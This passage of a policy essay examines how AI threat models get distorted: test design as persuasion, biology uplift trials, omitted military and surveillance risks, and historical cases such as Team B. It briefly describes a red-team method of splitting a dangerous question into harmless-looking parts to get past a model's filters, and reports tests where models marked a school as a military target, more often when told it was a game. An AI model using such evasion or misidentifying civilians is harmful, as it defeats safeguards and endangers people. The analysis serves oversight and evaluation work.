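The minister makes 70 correct decisions with the designed test, the same number as if she had released every model untested, so the test doesn't help her. Her decisions are still rational, because each is the best she can make given the test result. If she makes a mistake, it is letting the tester choose the design.

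A tester who wants models released can do the same in reverse. Suppose 60 of 100 models are dangerous, so the minister would restrict them all without a test. The tester designs a test that clears all 40 safe models and 39 of the dangerous ones. A cleared model is slightly less than 50% likely to be dangerous, so the minister releases all 79, compared with 40 under a perfect test. If only 30 models were dangerous, this tester would prefer no test, because the minister would release all 100 anyway.

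The minister correctly believes that a flagged model is 50% likely to be dangerous, so by the definition above, none of this has to distort her view of the risk. Distortion begins when someone further away, such as a journalist or legislator, takes "flagged" to mean "dangerous" and counts 60 dangerous models instead of 30.

A design with many false alarms does not prove bad intent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's rule of thumb that a proxy task should be at least as easy as the real harm also produces false alarms, which is reasonable because missing a dangerous model may be much worse than restricting a safe one. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) describes a way to check from data, in principle, whether someone is steering a decision-maker like this. But the check requires knowing how the decisions varied with the truth, and nobody has a reliable list of which AI models were really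 dangerous.

#### When the assumptions fail

The result depends on the minister knowing how the test works. If she doesn't know the false-alarm rate and assumes every flag is correct, the tester can get all 100 models restricted by flagging them all. Keeping a test's design secret therefore gives the tester more power than the theorem implies.

The tester must also commit to a design and report whatever it finds. An agency that runs five tests and publishes only the most alarming one breaks this assumption. Doing so could gain it a lot if the minister doesn't know about the other four tests, but would gain it nothing if the minister is fully rational. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with such a person, no other way of communicating serves the sender better than committing to a test and reporting the result.

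The example also assumes that the tester knows the minister's starting belief. If she starts at 25%, a flag from the designed test raises her belief only to 44%, and she restricts nothing. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. In the AI example, an unsure tester can leave a margin for error by flagging fewer safe models, which makes the test more informative. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* examines what happens when the two sides start from different beliefs, as a safety agency and a trade ministry might.

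The tester also needs to know the minister's limit. Robertson considers a judge who dreads a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can still benefit even if the judge's dread is extreme, but only if he does not underestimate it.

Finally, the minister must have no other evidence. If a second team with a perfect test examined the 60 flagged models, it would clear 30 of them, and the tester would be back at 30 restrictions. Even a mediocre second test would help, because at exactly 50% the minister is so close to her limit that almost any evidence of safety would change her mind.

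### How task design changes measured uplift

Real testers choose the task, the participants and the scoring method, though they can't set a false-alarm rate as precisely as the prosecutor does. Studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology show how much those choices matter.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, is an early example. Small teams spent seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. RAND concluded that the models of that time did not measurably change the risk. The teams used ordinary public versions of the models, and refusals hindered them. The results were also sensitive to who was on each team, as *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* pointed out when the study came out. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic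 Scientists* that there were only 15 groups of three, and argued that this experiment and a similar one by OpenAI should guide later research instead of settling the question.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

A much larger trial in the later research tested whether people could both plan the work and do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions for the tasks and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

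The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A journalist could fairly write in a headline that AI gave novices no significant help.

The model group did better on other measures from the same trial. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The model group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the work. They combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

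The main result is inconclusive because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An official could play down the threat by quoting the 5.2% and 6.6%, or play it up by quoting the combined estimate of 1.4. Either would mislead people by leaving out the uncertainty. Hong and colleagues made such selective quoting harder by registering their main outcome before the trial began and labelling the combined estimate as a later addition.

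#### The same generation of models on a screen

Another study from February 2026 used models from the same period and found a far larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices questions and computer tasks in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

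The difference lies mostly in the tasks. An on-screen test requires only a correct answer, but in the laboratory someone still has to do the work by hand, notice when the cells are dying and work out why. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Bad advice from the models was another obstacle, besides the novices' lack of hands-on skill. Joe Torres, an author of the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice. Novices often couldn't catch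 these errors, though experts might have.

Users also failed to use the models' full capabilities. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Training participants better could therefore raise the measured uplift without any change to the model.

The two studies answer different questions, so neither gives the "true" uplift. An agency has reason to prefer the screen tasks if it is worried about people learning what to do, and the laboratory study if it is worried about people carrying it out. The agency distorts the threat model if it picks the study with the convenient number and presents that number as the answer to both questions.

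#### Recent trials by developers

Developers mostly run smaller, paper-based trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Of the seven developers in that comparison, only Anthropic had run such a trial.

To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. They were significantly better than protocols from a control group of six people who had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average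 below 1.8 notable.

The scoring method greatly affects the measured uplift. Mythos Preview was a clear improvement when Anthropic counted failures. But no participant produced a protocol without a critical failure, so if Anthropic had scored each protocol as workable or not, every group would have scored zero and the results would have shown no uplift. Counting failures gives earlier warning that models are improving, while the all-or-nothing score is closer to the success probability in the risk formula.

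These trials differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams of three with mixed skills | Plan an attack | Public models of 2023 | No measurable change |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Mid-2025, no safety classifiers | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | Mostly mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate |
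| Anthropic | Biologists with PhDs | Write a protocol | Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than with the internet alone |

Models have probably become more dangerous, but the table doesn't measure that change. Anthropic's participants knew far more biology than the novices and did no laboratory work. Within Anthropic's own series, the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, whose users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. With about ten people in each group, chance could also explain the difference. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models and the same kind of novices would show how much the models have changed, and adding a group of PhD biologists would show how much the results depend on the user.

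Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that many of the developers' tests are too opaque for outsiders to know what they measure, and that the tests arguably miss important physical obstacles. An attacker has to obtain materials, grow the organism, keep it stable and release it, and a trial usually covers only some of these steps.

Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. She concludes that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. That is right about the odds, but the risk also depends on the harm. If a model makes one of the seven steps certain, the attack's chance of success rises from about 0.8% to 1.6%. With one attempt every hundred years and $1 trillion of harm per success, that increase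 adds about $78 million a year to the expected harm.

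## Omission: the risks that official priorities leave out

Developers and government agencies have spent years testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons. They have done much less to test whether the same models help a government track protesters or choose missile targets. If those uses make up a large part of the risk, a threat model that leaves them out is distorted, however good the biology tests are. Heidy Khlaaf and several colleagues have made this objection. Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

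### Surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue roughly as follows:

1. The debate about AI and national security has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. AI's help with such weapons is still hypothetical, whereas armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting, and civilians have died as a result.
3. The rules that grew out of the debate about those weapons do not reach surveillance and targeting.
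4. The focus on those weapons therefore hides a more pressing danger.

The claim about the debate is well supported. The Straits Times column *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions* pointed out that none of the new AI safety institutes in Western countries and Japan governed military uses. Khlaaf and her colleagues do not include cyberattacks in the narrow focus they criticize, but their objection easily extends to a focus on cyberattacks, since Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability.

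In 2024, the evidence on military use was too thin to support the argument. The main examples were Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that use personal data to suggest targets in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test. Their examples of foundation models in war were mostly proposals and sales pitches. The evidence is better now. The US commander in the Iran war has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, although he did not name them. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played a part in the strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed at least 168 people.

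The rules in question included President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model was that large in 2024, and a small model adapted with military data could help with targeting and still be far below the limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the objection to narrow scope still applies to tests that measure dangerous capabilities directly, because they cover only the capabilities on their list.

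The conclusion is the weakest part because it says that the focus on biological weapons caused the gap in outside scrutiny of governments' weapons and intelligence work. Governments have their own reasons for keeping outsiders away from that work. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it probably would even if nobody had ever worried about AI and biology. Ending the focus on biological weapons might not narrow the gap at all.

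### Safety standards for military AI

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) discusses a related concern about standards. It starts from the numerical risk limits that engineers of nuclear plants and defence systems work to. On one common scale, a safety function at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the weakest level up to once in ten. A target-recognition system that misread one image in fifty would reach only the weakest level.

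AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from this tradition but attach no comparable numbers to them. Khlaaf and West argue that military standards will fall if armed forces accept the companies' looser tests. Civilian standards could then fall too, possibly including those for policing, energy and border control, because military and civilian standards are often based on each other.

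For the first part of this process, they cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon task force on foundation models that chose to evaluate general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice. They give no example of a civilian standard that fell as a result, and they present that part as a possibility. Military standards can also weaken without the influence of developers' vocabulary. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that one argued adversaries won't care about having a human involved.

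The paper mainly blames companies and AI safety organisations, which it accuses of taking over decisions that belong to elected governments. Here developers influence officials, the reverse of governments influencing tests. This becomes relevant to developers' threat models if officials adopt a company's loose threshold and then issue it as guidance to the whole industry.

### The case for specialised testing

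The best reply to Khlaaf is that surveillance and targeting do harm, but government and outside researchers should divide the testing between them. A biological attack could kill so many people that even a small change in its probability matters. Testing whether a model could help with one takes skills and sometimes secret information that few people outside government have, and CAISI cannot test everything on $10 million a year. Outside researchers can test for other harms. For example, a university team can check a model for discrimination by sending it 10,000 job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often the answer changes.

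Specialists may also have plenty left to do on biology. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed assessments create a false sense of security by putting too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge, practical skill that instructions supposedly can't convey. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against their view, since only about one novice in twenty finished the core tasks. But if Brent and McKelvey are right, moving an agency's biologists to other subjects would weaken tests that already understate a catastrophic risk.

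Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, gave an official version of this reply when he told a parliamentary committee chair that UK AISI would not focus on bias because his department was handling it elsewhere (Kyle, 2025). He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance. The government was therefore still addressing bias, but with different tools. Nothing he described involves testing frontier models before release, which is UK AISI's particular strength.

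#### What outsiders can test

In November 2026 Vals, a private evaluator whose customers include parts of the US government, published tests of whether commercial models would pick out military targets. Its researchers showed models from eight companies computer-generated drone images and real satellite photographs, including some of Minab. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school there as a military objective in 22 of 32 attempts and that OpenAI's models never did. When the researchers told the models that the exercise was a game, three OpenAI models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times.

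NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* points out that no automated filter intervened, although the same companies run such filters on requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Khlaaf's argument would lead one to expect this concentration of safeguards in the areas that have been tested. Anthropic said it was already building more safeguards before the Vals report.

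Outsiders can test for some of the risks that agencies leave out. But Vals did not have the versions that companies adapt for governments, and it did not reproduce the legal checks and human oversight of a real operation. Its results are good evidence that a member of the public could misuse the commercial models, but weak evidence about what happens inside an army. Most of the people who could test the government versions work for the government that uses them or for its suppliers. The case for leaving omitted risks to outside testers is therefore convincing for discrimination, which can be tested on a public model, but much weaker for surveillance and targeting.

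The same limit affects outsiders who study how models advise on conflicts. Whelan and Frant (2026), in *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, tested three leading models on 13 conflict scenarios. The models scored 0.65 out of 1 for taking women into account when the prompt named the groups affected, and 0.08 when it used the terse format of a field report. An army would want to know this before relying on a model's advice, but its own version of the model might score differently.

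#### A developer's test of targeting

Developers can also fill gaps themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes cybersecurity and biological risk as among the best-studied kinds of misuse before turning to the work of intelligence analysts and weapons engineers.

In one test, models received simulated social media posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. They had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people by how interesting they would be to an intelligence agency. A typical case had about 37,000 words of posts, which would take an analyst around two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

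In another test, models wrote flight software for a simulated drone. With software by Claude Opus 5, the drone hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%, but almost never hit a camouflaged vehicle. Anthropic acknowledges that a simulation is no substitute for testing real hardware.

These tests weaken the claim that official priorities keep developers from studying targeting, because Anthropic studied it while its government partners focused on other subjects. However, Anthropic's threat model covers people who misuse its platform, and the company looks for ways to block them. A police force that bought access under contract and used it on a protest movement would need the same abilities, but a filter against misuse might not apply to it. To cover that case, a developer would need a scenario in which a government tries to identify organisers and the obstacles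 include courts and legislators as well as technical safeguards.

### Changes of priority in 2025

The British and American governments both changed their testing priorities in the first half of 2025, and the documents are public enough to compare.

On February 14 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the experts who expressed concern in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency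 drops focus on bias in AI*.

Kyle said in the same announcement that the Institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the renaming ruled out work that the Institute was hardly doing, and the new crime team widened its coverage. In July 2025, researchers from the Institute and several universities published an experiment on political persuasion by AI with nearly 77,000 participants. This fits Kyle and Hogarth's account, although the researchers may well have begun the experiment before the renaming.

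The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. Kyle's letter describes a narrower purpose, assessing models' scientific capabilities that could have both civilian and military uses. The letter also mentions risks from the models themselves, so the UK institute's new remit was not limited to threats from human attackers.

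In March 2025, NIST issued new terms for outside scientists working with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", according to a Wired article republished as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. It also dropped references to tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic material. B&T's *Trump Wants America First AI In A Bid To Remove AI Safety* reports that the earlier terms had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth.

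The administration's AI Action Plan went further in July, recommending that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It proposed that CAISI work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It still proposed research on political slant in Chinese models, including whether they repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

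For American large language models, the plan recommended that the government buy only from developers that keep their models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A developer that sells to agencies has more reason to act on this purchasing condition than on a change of wording in a voluntary guide.

These documents changed what officials asked for, but it is harder to tell whether they changed any developer's tests, because a developer might keep checking for bias if its customers demanded it. The earlier priorities had not always led to much work. Even under President Biden, bias and discrimination were often "inadequately addressed" at NIST, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*. The effect of removing a subject depends on how many tests the old wording had produced, and nobody has published a count of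 those tests.

### China's list of risks

China's approach makes official priorities much easier to see. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on November 1, 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods (8 risks)
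- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation (7)
- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised services such as medical information (2)

The state chooses the risks, and developers have to build and maintain banks of test questions about them. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but regulators refer to it when they enforce AI rules, as Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, explains. It has three main pass marks:

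| Questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Legitimate questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The limit on refusing legitimate questions stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. But the pass mark for refusals is an average, so it can hide failures on a single risk. The questions a model should refuse cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, so a sample of 300 has about 18 on each. The model can answer 15 of the 300 and still pass, so it could answer 15 of the 18 questions on ethnic discrimination if it refused all the others.

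The Chinese list includes discrimination, which the British and American agencies have set aside, but none of its five groups is about biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer using only this list could pass without running any of the tests that dominate the Western debate. The list also includes subversion of the state as a risk, but not a state's use of AI to find its critics. The official priorities in Britain and the United States also omit this risk.

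The standard is also the clearest example here of government influence, because a developer that writes questions about subversion to meet regulators' expectations would probably not have written them otherwise. The list is public, like the EU's, but publishing it does not make officials willing to fix its omissions.

### OpenAI and persuasion

American policy is harder to connect to a particular test. The best candidate is a change in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities to track and how to respond to them. The first version, from December 2023, listed four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in a new version published on April 15, 2025. The company planned to address that risk through rules for its models' behaviour,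 limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

The timing is mixed evidence of government influence. The change came two months after the UK set bias and free speech aside, and a month after NIST dropped its interest in labelling synthetic content. But it came three months before the Action Plan, so the plan can't have caused it, although OpenAI might have guessed what was coming. OpenAI had also begun to reconsider how to assess persuasion by February 2025, before NIST issued its new terms, and kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its developer interface while it did so.

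OpenAI's own reason was that its new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow shift in voters' opinions is hard to measure and would rarely qualify. These criteria favour the same sudden catastrophes that officials worry about. OpenAI might have followed the officials' lead or reached the same view independently, as many biosecurity researchers have.

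OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the persuasion category, since doing so removed one possible obstacle to future releases. The company had rated o1 as a medium risk for persuasion in December 2024, and the old framework would have blocked the release of any model that remained at high risk after safeguards.

There would be strong evidence of government influence if a dated draft still listed persuasion as a tracked risk, an official then sent a message, and a new draft left persuasion out. Staff testimony that they dropped persuasion because an official act made them fear losing contracts would also be evidence of influence. An internal decision to drop it before Trump's inauguration would be evidence against it.

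Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, under the same administration, so Washington's priorities did not force all American developers to drop the subject. The EU's Code of Practice, published that July, requires signatories to analyse harmful manipulation, and Google signed it. If a government influenced Google's decision, it was more likely the European Union than the United States. OpenAI also signed the Code, so it has to analyse manipulation for European regulators whether or not its own framework tracks persuasion.

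The public record does not show that officials caused OpenAI's decision. It is more consistent with an internal review, possibly motivated by the company's commercial interest, but it does not rule out a private conversation with an official.

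## Overstated and understated threats

Officials can also misjudge the threats they list. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as more likely or more severe than the evidence supports, and understatement is the opposite error. Presenting a worst case is neither if the person presenting it also says how unlikely or uncertain it is.

In the invented water-utility test, the uplift was 20 percentage points, but with only 20 volunteers in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 46. An official could honestly warn that the test doesn't rule out a worst case of 46 points, but telling utilities to expect 46 would overstate the threat. A lobbyist for the developer might announce that the test found "no significant uplift". This is true in the statistical sense, but most listeners would conclude that the model doesn't help attackers, which the test didn't show.

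A worst-case estimate can become an overstatement without anyone intending to mislead. For example, an agency might write "up to 46 points", a minister might shorten this to "46 points", and a newspaper might then report that AI lets nearly half of all novices break into a utility.

### Why officials overstate or understate threats

An agency that exists to counter a threat has a financial reason to overstate it. For example, a former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI needs about $60 million a year, partly to test Chinese models regularly. Congress would be less likely to pay for this after repeated reassuring results. But an agency may also play down a threat if admitting it would bring more work without more staff.

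Fear of blame has a similar effect. An official who dismisses a threat may lose their job if the attack happens, whereas few people remember a warning about an attack that never came. Suppose a missed attack costs the official *m*, a false alarm costs *f*, and the attack has probability *p*. The official is better off giving a warning when:

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, which means *p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

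If a missed attack hurts an official 19 times as much as a false alarm, the official will warn about any threat that is more than 5% likely. False alarms also cost companies and their customers money, so the ratio for the country might be only 4 to 1. The country would then want a warning only if the threat were more than 20% likely. In June 2026, for instance, the burden of the export directive fell mostly on Anthropic and its users.

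An official who warns of a 10% risk of attack isn't overstating the threat if the warning includes that figure. But a minister can easily ignore such a warning, so an official who wants protection from blame may be tempted to call the attack likely. Fear of blame can also lead people to understate a threat, because someone who approved a model last month won't be eager to find out that it was dangerous.

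Rivalry with another state can lead officials to overstate and understate threats in the same speech. A government that wants its own companies to win customers has reason to describe the rival's products as both dangerous and inferior. Armed forces seeking money for new weapons, by contrast, have reason to exaggerate what the rival can do.

The cost of defences usually encourages people to understate threats. If the official scenario has eight attackers instead of four, whoever has to pay for the extra guards will probably argue that four is more realistic. They may be right, because they know their site well, but they would have the same financial reason to argue for four if they were wrong.

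Any of these pressures can affect the scenario, the measurement or how people use the result. It matters which of the three is affected, because a more accurate test won't correct a false assumption about the attacker, and a minister can exaggerate the result of even a perfect test.

### Team B

In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought US intelligence was underestimating the progress of Soviet strategic weapons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, approved an experiment in which outsiders would reassess the evidence. One panel examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another examined air defences. A third, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategy and objectives.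 The name "Team B" usually refers to this third panel.

The third panel had the hardest subject, Soviet intentions, because satellites cannot photograph them. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that the panel's members included General Daniel Graham and Paul Wolfowitz, and that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* called them all hard-liners. According to Powerbase's *Team B*, the Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff later said the panel's more ominous findings were no surprise given its ominous assumptions.

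Team B's most important claim was that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials* (2009) contradicts this. According to the interviews, the high command understood how devastating such a war would be and was determined to avoid using nuclear weapons. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study also found that Moscow could not win even if it struck first. The study is stronger evidence than the interviews, because former officials have reason to remember themselves as cautious.

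Some of Team B's more concrete claims also failed. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the number it had. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. By that reasoning, finding a system and finding nothing would both have counted as evidence of the threat. Team B also argued that the Soviet Union did not face the same financial constraints as the West, which looks wrong given the Soviet economic crisis of the 1980s.

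The panel had a point about the CIA's methods. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of its criticism and agreed that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The review also found that Team B lacked documentation and that its charge of consistent underestimation was "far too simplistic". William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, concluded from the interviews that the CIA's regular analysts had also misunderstood Soviet nuclear thinking. One defender of the panel, quoted in *Team B*, claims that Russian sources proved it right on all the key issues. The panel may have been right that the Soviet armed forces prepared to fight a nuclear war, but those preparations do not show that they expected to win it.

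Team B's error was mainly in its scenario. It assumed the adversary had aggressive aims and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. People then used its report to support the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy America's missiles.

This also applies to AI when a threat model depends on someone's intentions. Testing a model can show whether it can write malware, but not whether a foreign intelligence service plans to attack water utilities. An official who takes the lack of such attacks as a sign of a well-hidden campaign would repeat the submarine error. Before looking at the evidence, officials should name a finding that would lower their estimate of the threat.

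### Millennium Challenge

In 2002 the Pentagon held a three-week war game to test new ways of fighting. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, according to an Army Times article reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team, which played a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats.

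The organisers brought the ships back and continued. *Millennium Challenge* quotes General Peter Pace, who defended this by asking whether it was better to leave a force idle for 13 days or to revive it and learn more. The decision was reasonable, since thousands of people had come to test other parts of the plan.

The later restrictions are harder to defend. The organisers ordered the red team to switch on its anti-aircraft radar so that the Americans could destroy it, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper also said they banned some of his weapons and made him reveal where some of his units were. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who helped run the game, replied that Van Riper had been free to act in some parts of the exercise and constrained in others. But the military command responsible for the exercise acknowledged in its review that it had constrained the red team's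 free play to ensure an American victory, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

The scenario itself was good enough to expose a serious weakness. The measurement was flawed, because the American victory after the restrictions showed little about whether the new methods worked. Van Riper objected most to how the result was used. In an interview reprinted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), he complained that the military was passing an idea that had "never been truly validated" to its operational forces. Engelhardt, writing in the Los Angeles Times, alleged that the Pentagon had scripted the game to support an invasion of Iraq it had already decided on. The admitted scripting doesn't establish that motive, since officials might equally have wanted to protect an expensive new doctrine.

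A red-team exercise on an AI model could easily go the same way. Suppose an outside tester gets past a developer's filters in the first hour by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The developer bans that method for the rest of the week so that the tester will look for other weaknesses, and the tester finds none. The ban is sensible if the developer reports both results. If it reports only that the filters withstood a week of attacks, it understates the threat. Repeating an AI test costs much less than repeating a $250 million war game, so the developer has less excuse for skipping a second test, with the first weakness fixed and every method allowed.

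### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires US nuclear power plants to be able to defend against an official attack scenario called the design basis threat. The scenario specifies details including the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of a vehicle bomb. In April 2003 the NRC made the scenario more demanding in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The change affected 65 sites, whose owners had to pay for the extra security.

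Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later compared the final scenario with what the NRC's threat analysts had first recommended. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) concluded that the process was generally logical and that the number of attackers roughly matched the analysts' recommendation, but other parts of the scenario did not match. The analysts had changed some of their recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to certain proposals, including some of the weapons.

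NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. They may have been right, because a plant's security staff can know something that makes a weapon less useful to attackers. But GAO found that the process made it look as though the NRC had based the changes on what the industry considered reasonable and affordable to defend against. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that GAO had exposed "inappropriate influence". GAO's finding, though, concerned how the changes looked and did not establish why the analysts made them.

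GAO proposed that a different office collect the industry's comments so that the analysts could assess the threat without them. The commissioners would then see both the analysis and the comments before deciding. GAO considers the recommendation implemented because the NRC decided that its threat analysts would no longer be responsible for collecting industry feedback early in a revision. In 2005, Congress had also required the NRC to consider 12 factors, including modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The NRC later proposed extending the scenario to attacks by boat and to vehicle bombs coordinated with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

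If the industry's objections did influence the analysts, the scenario itself was flawed, and even a perfect test of a plant's guards would not have revealed the flaw. Guards might defeat every attacker in an exercise because the scenario left out a weapon they could not have defended against.

Limiting what a private company has to defend against can be legitimate. Plants don't have to repel a foreign army, which is the government's job. The problem comes when someone lowers the threat estimate to match the defences a company can afford. If analysts expect eight attackers and a plant can afford enough guards to stop only five, the record should show both numbers, so that the government knows about the gap and can decide whether to fill it.

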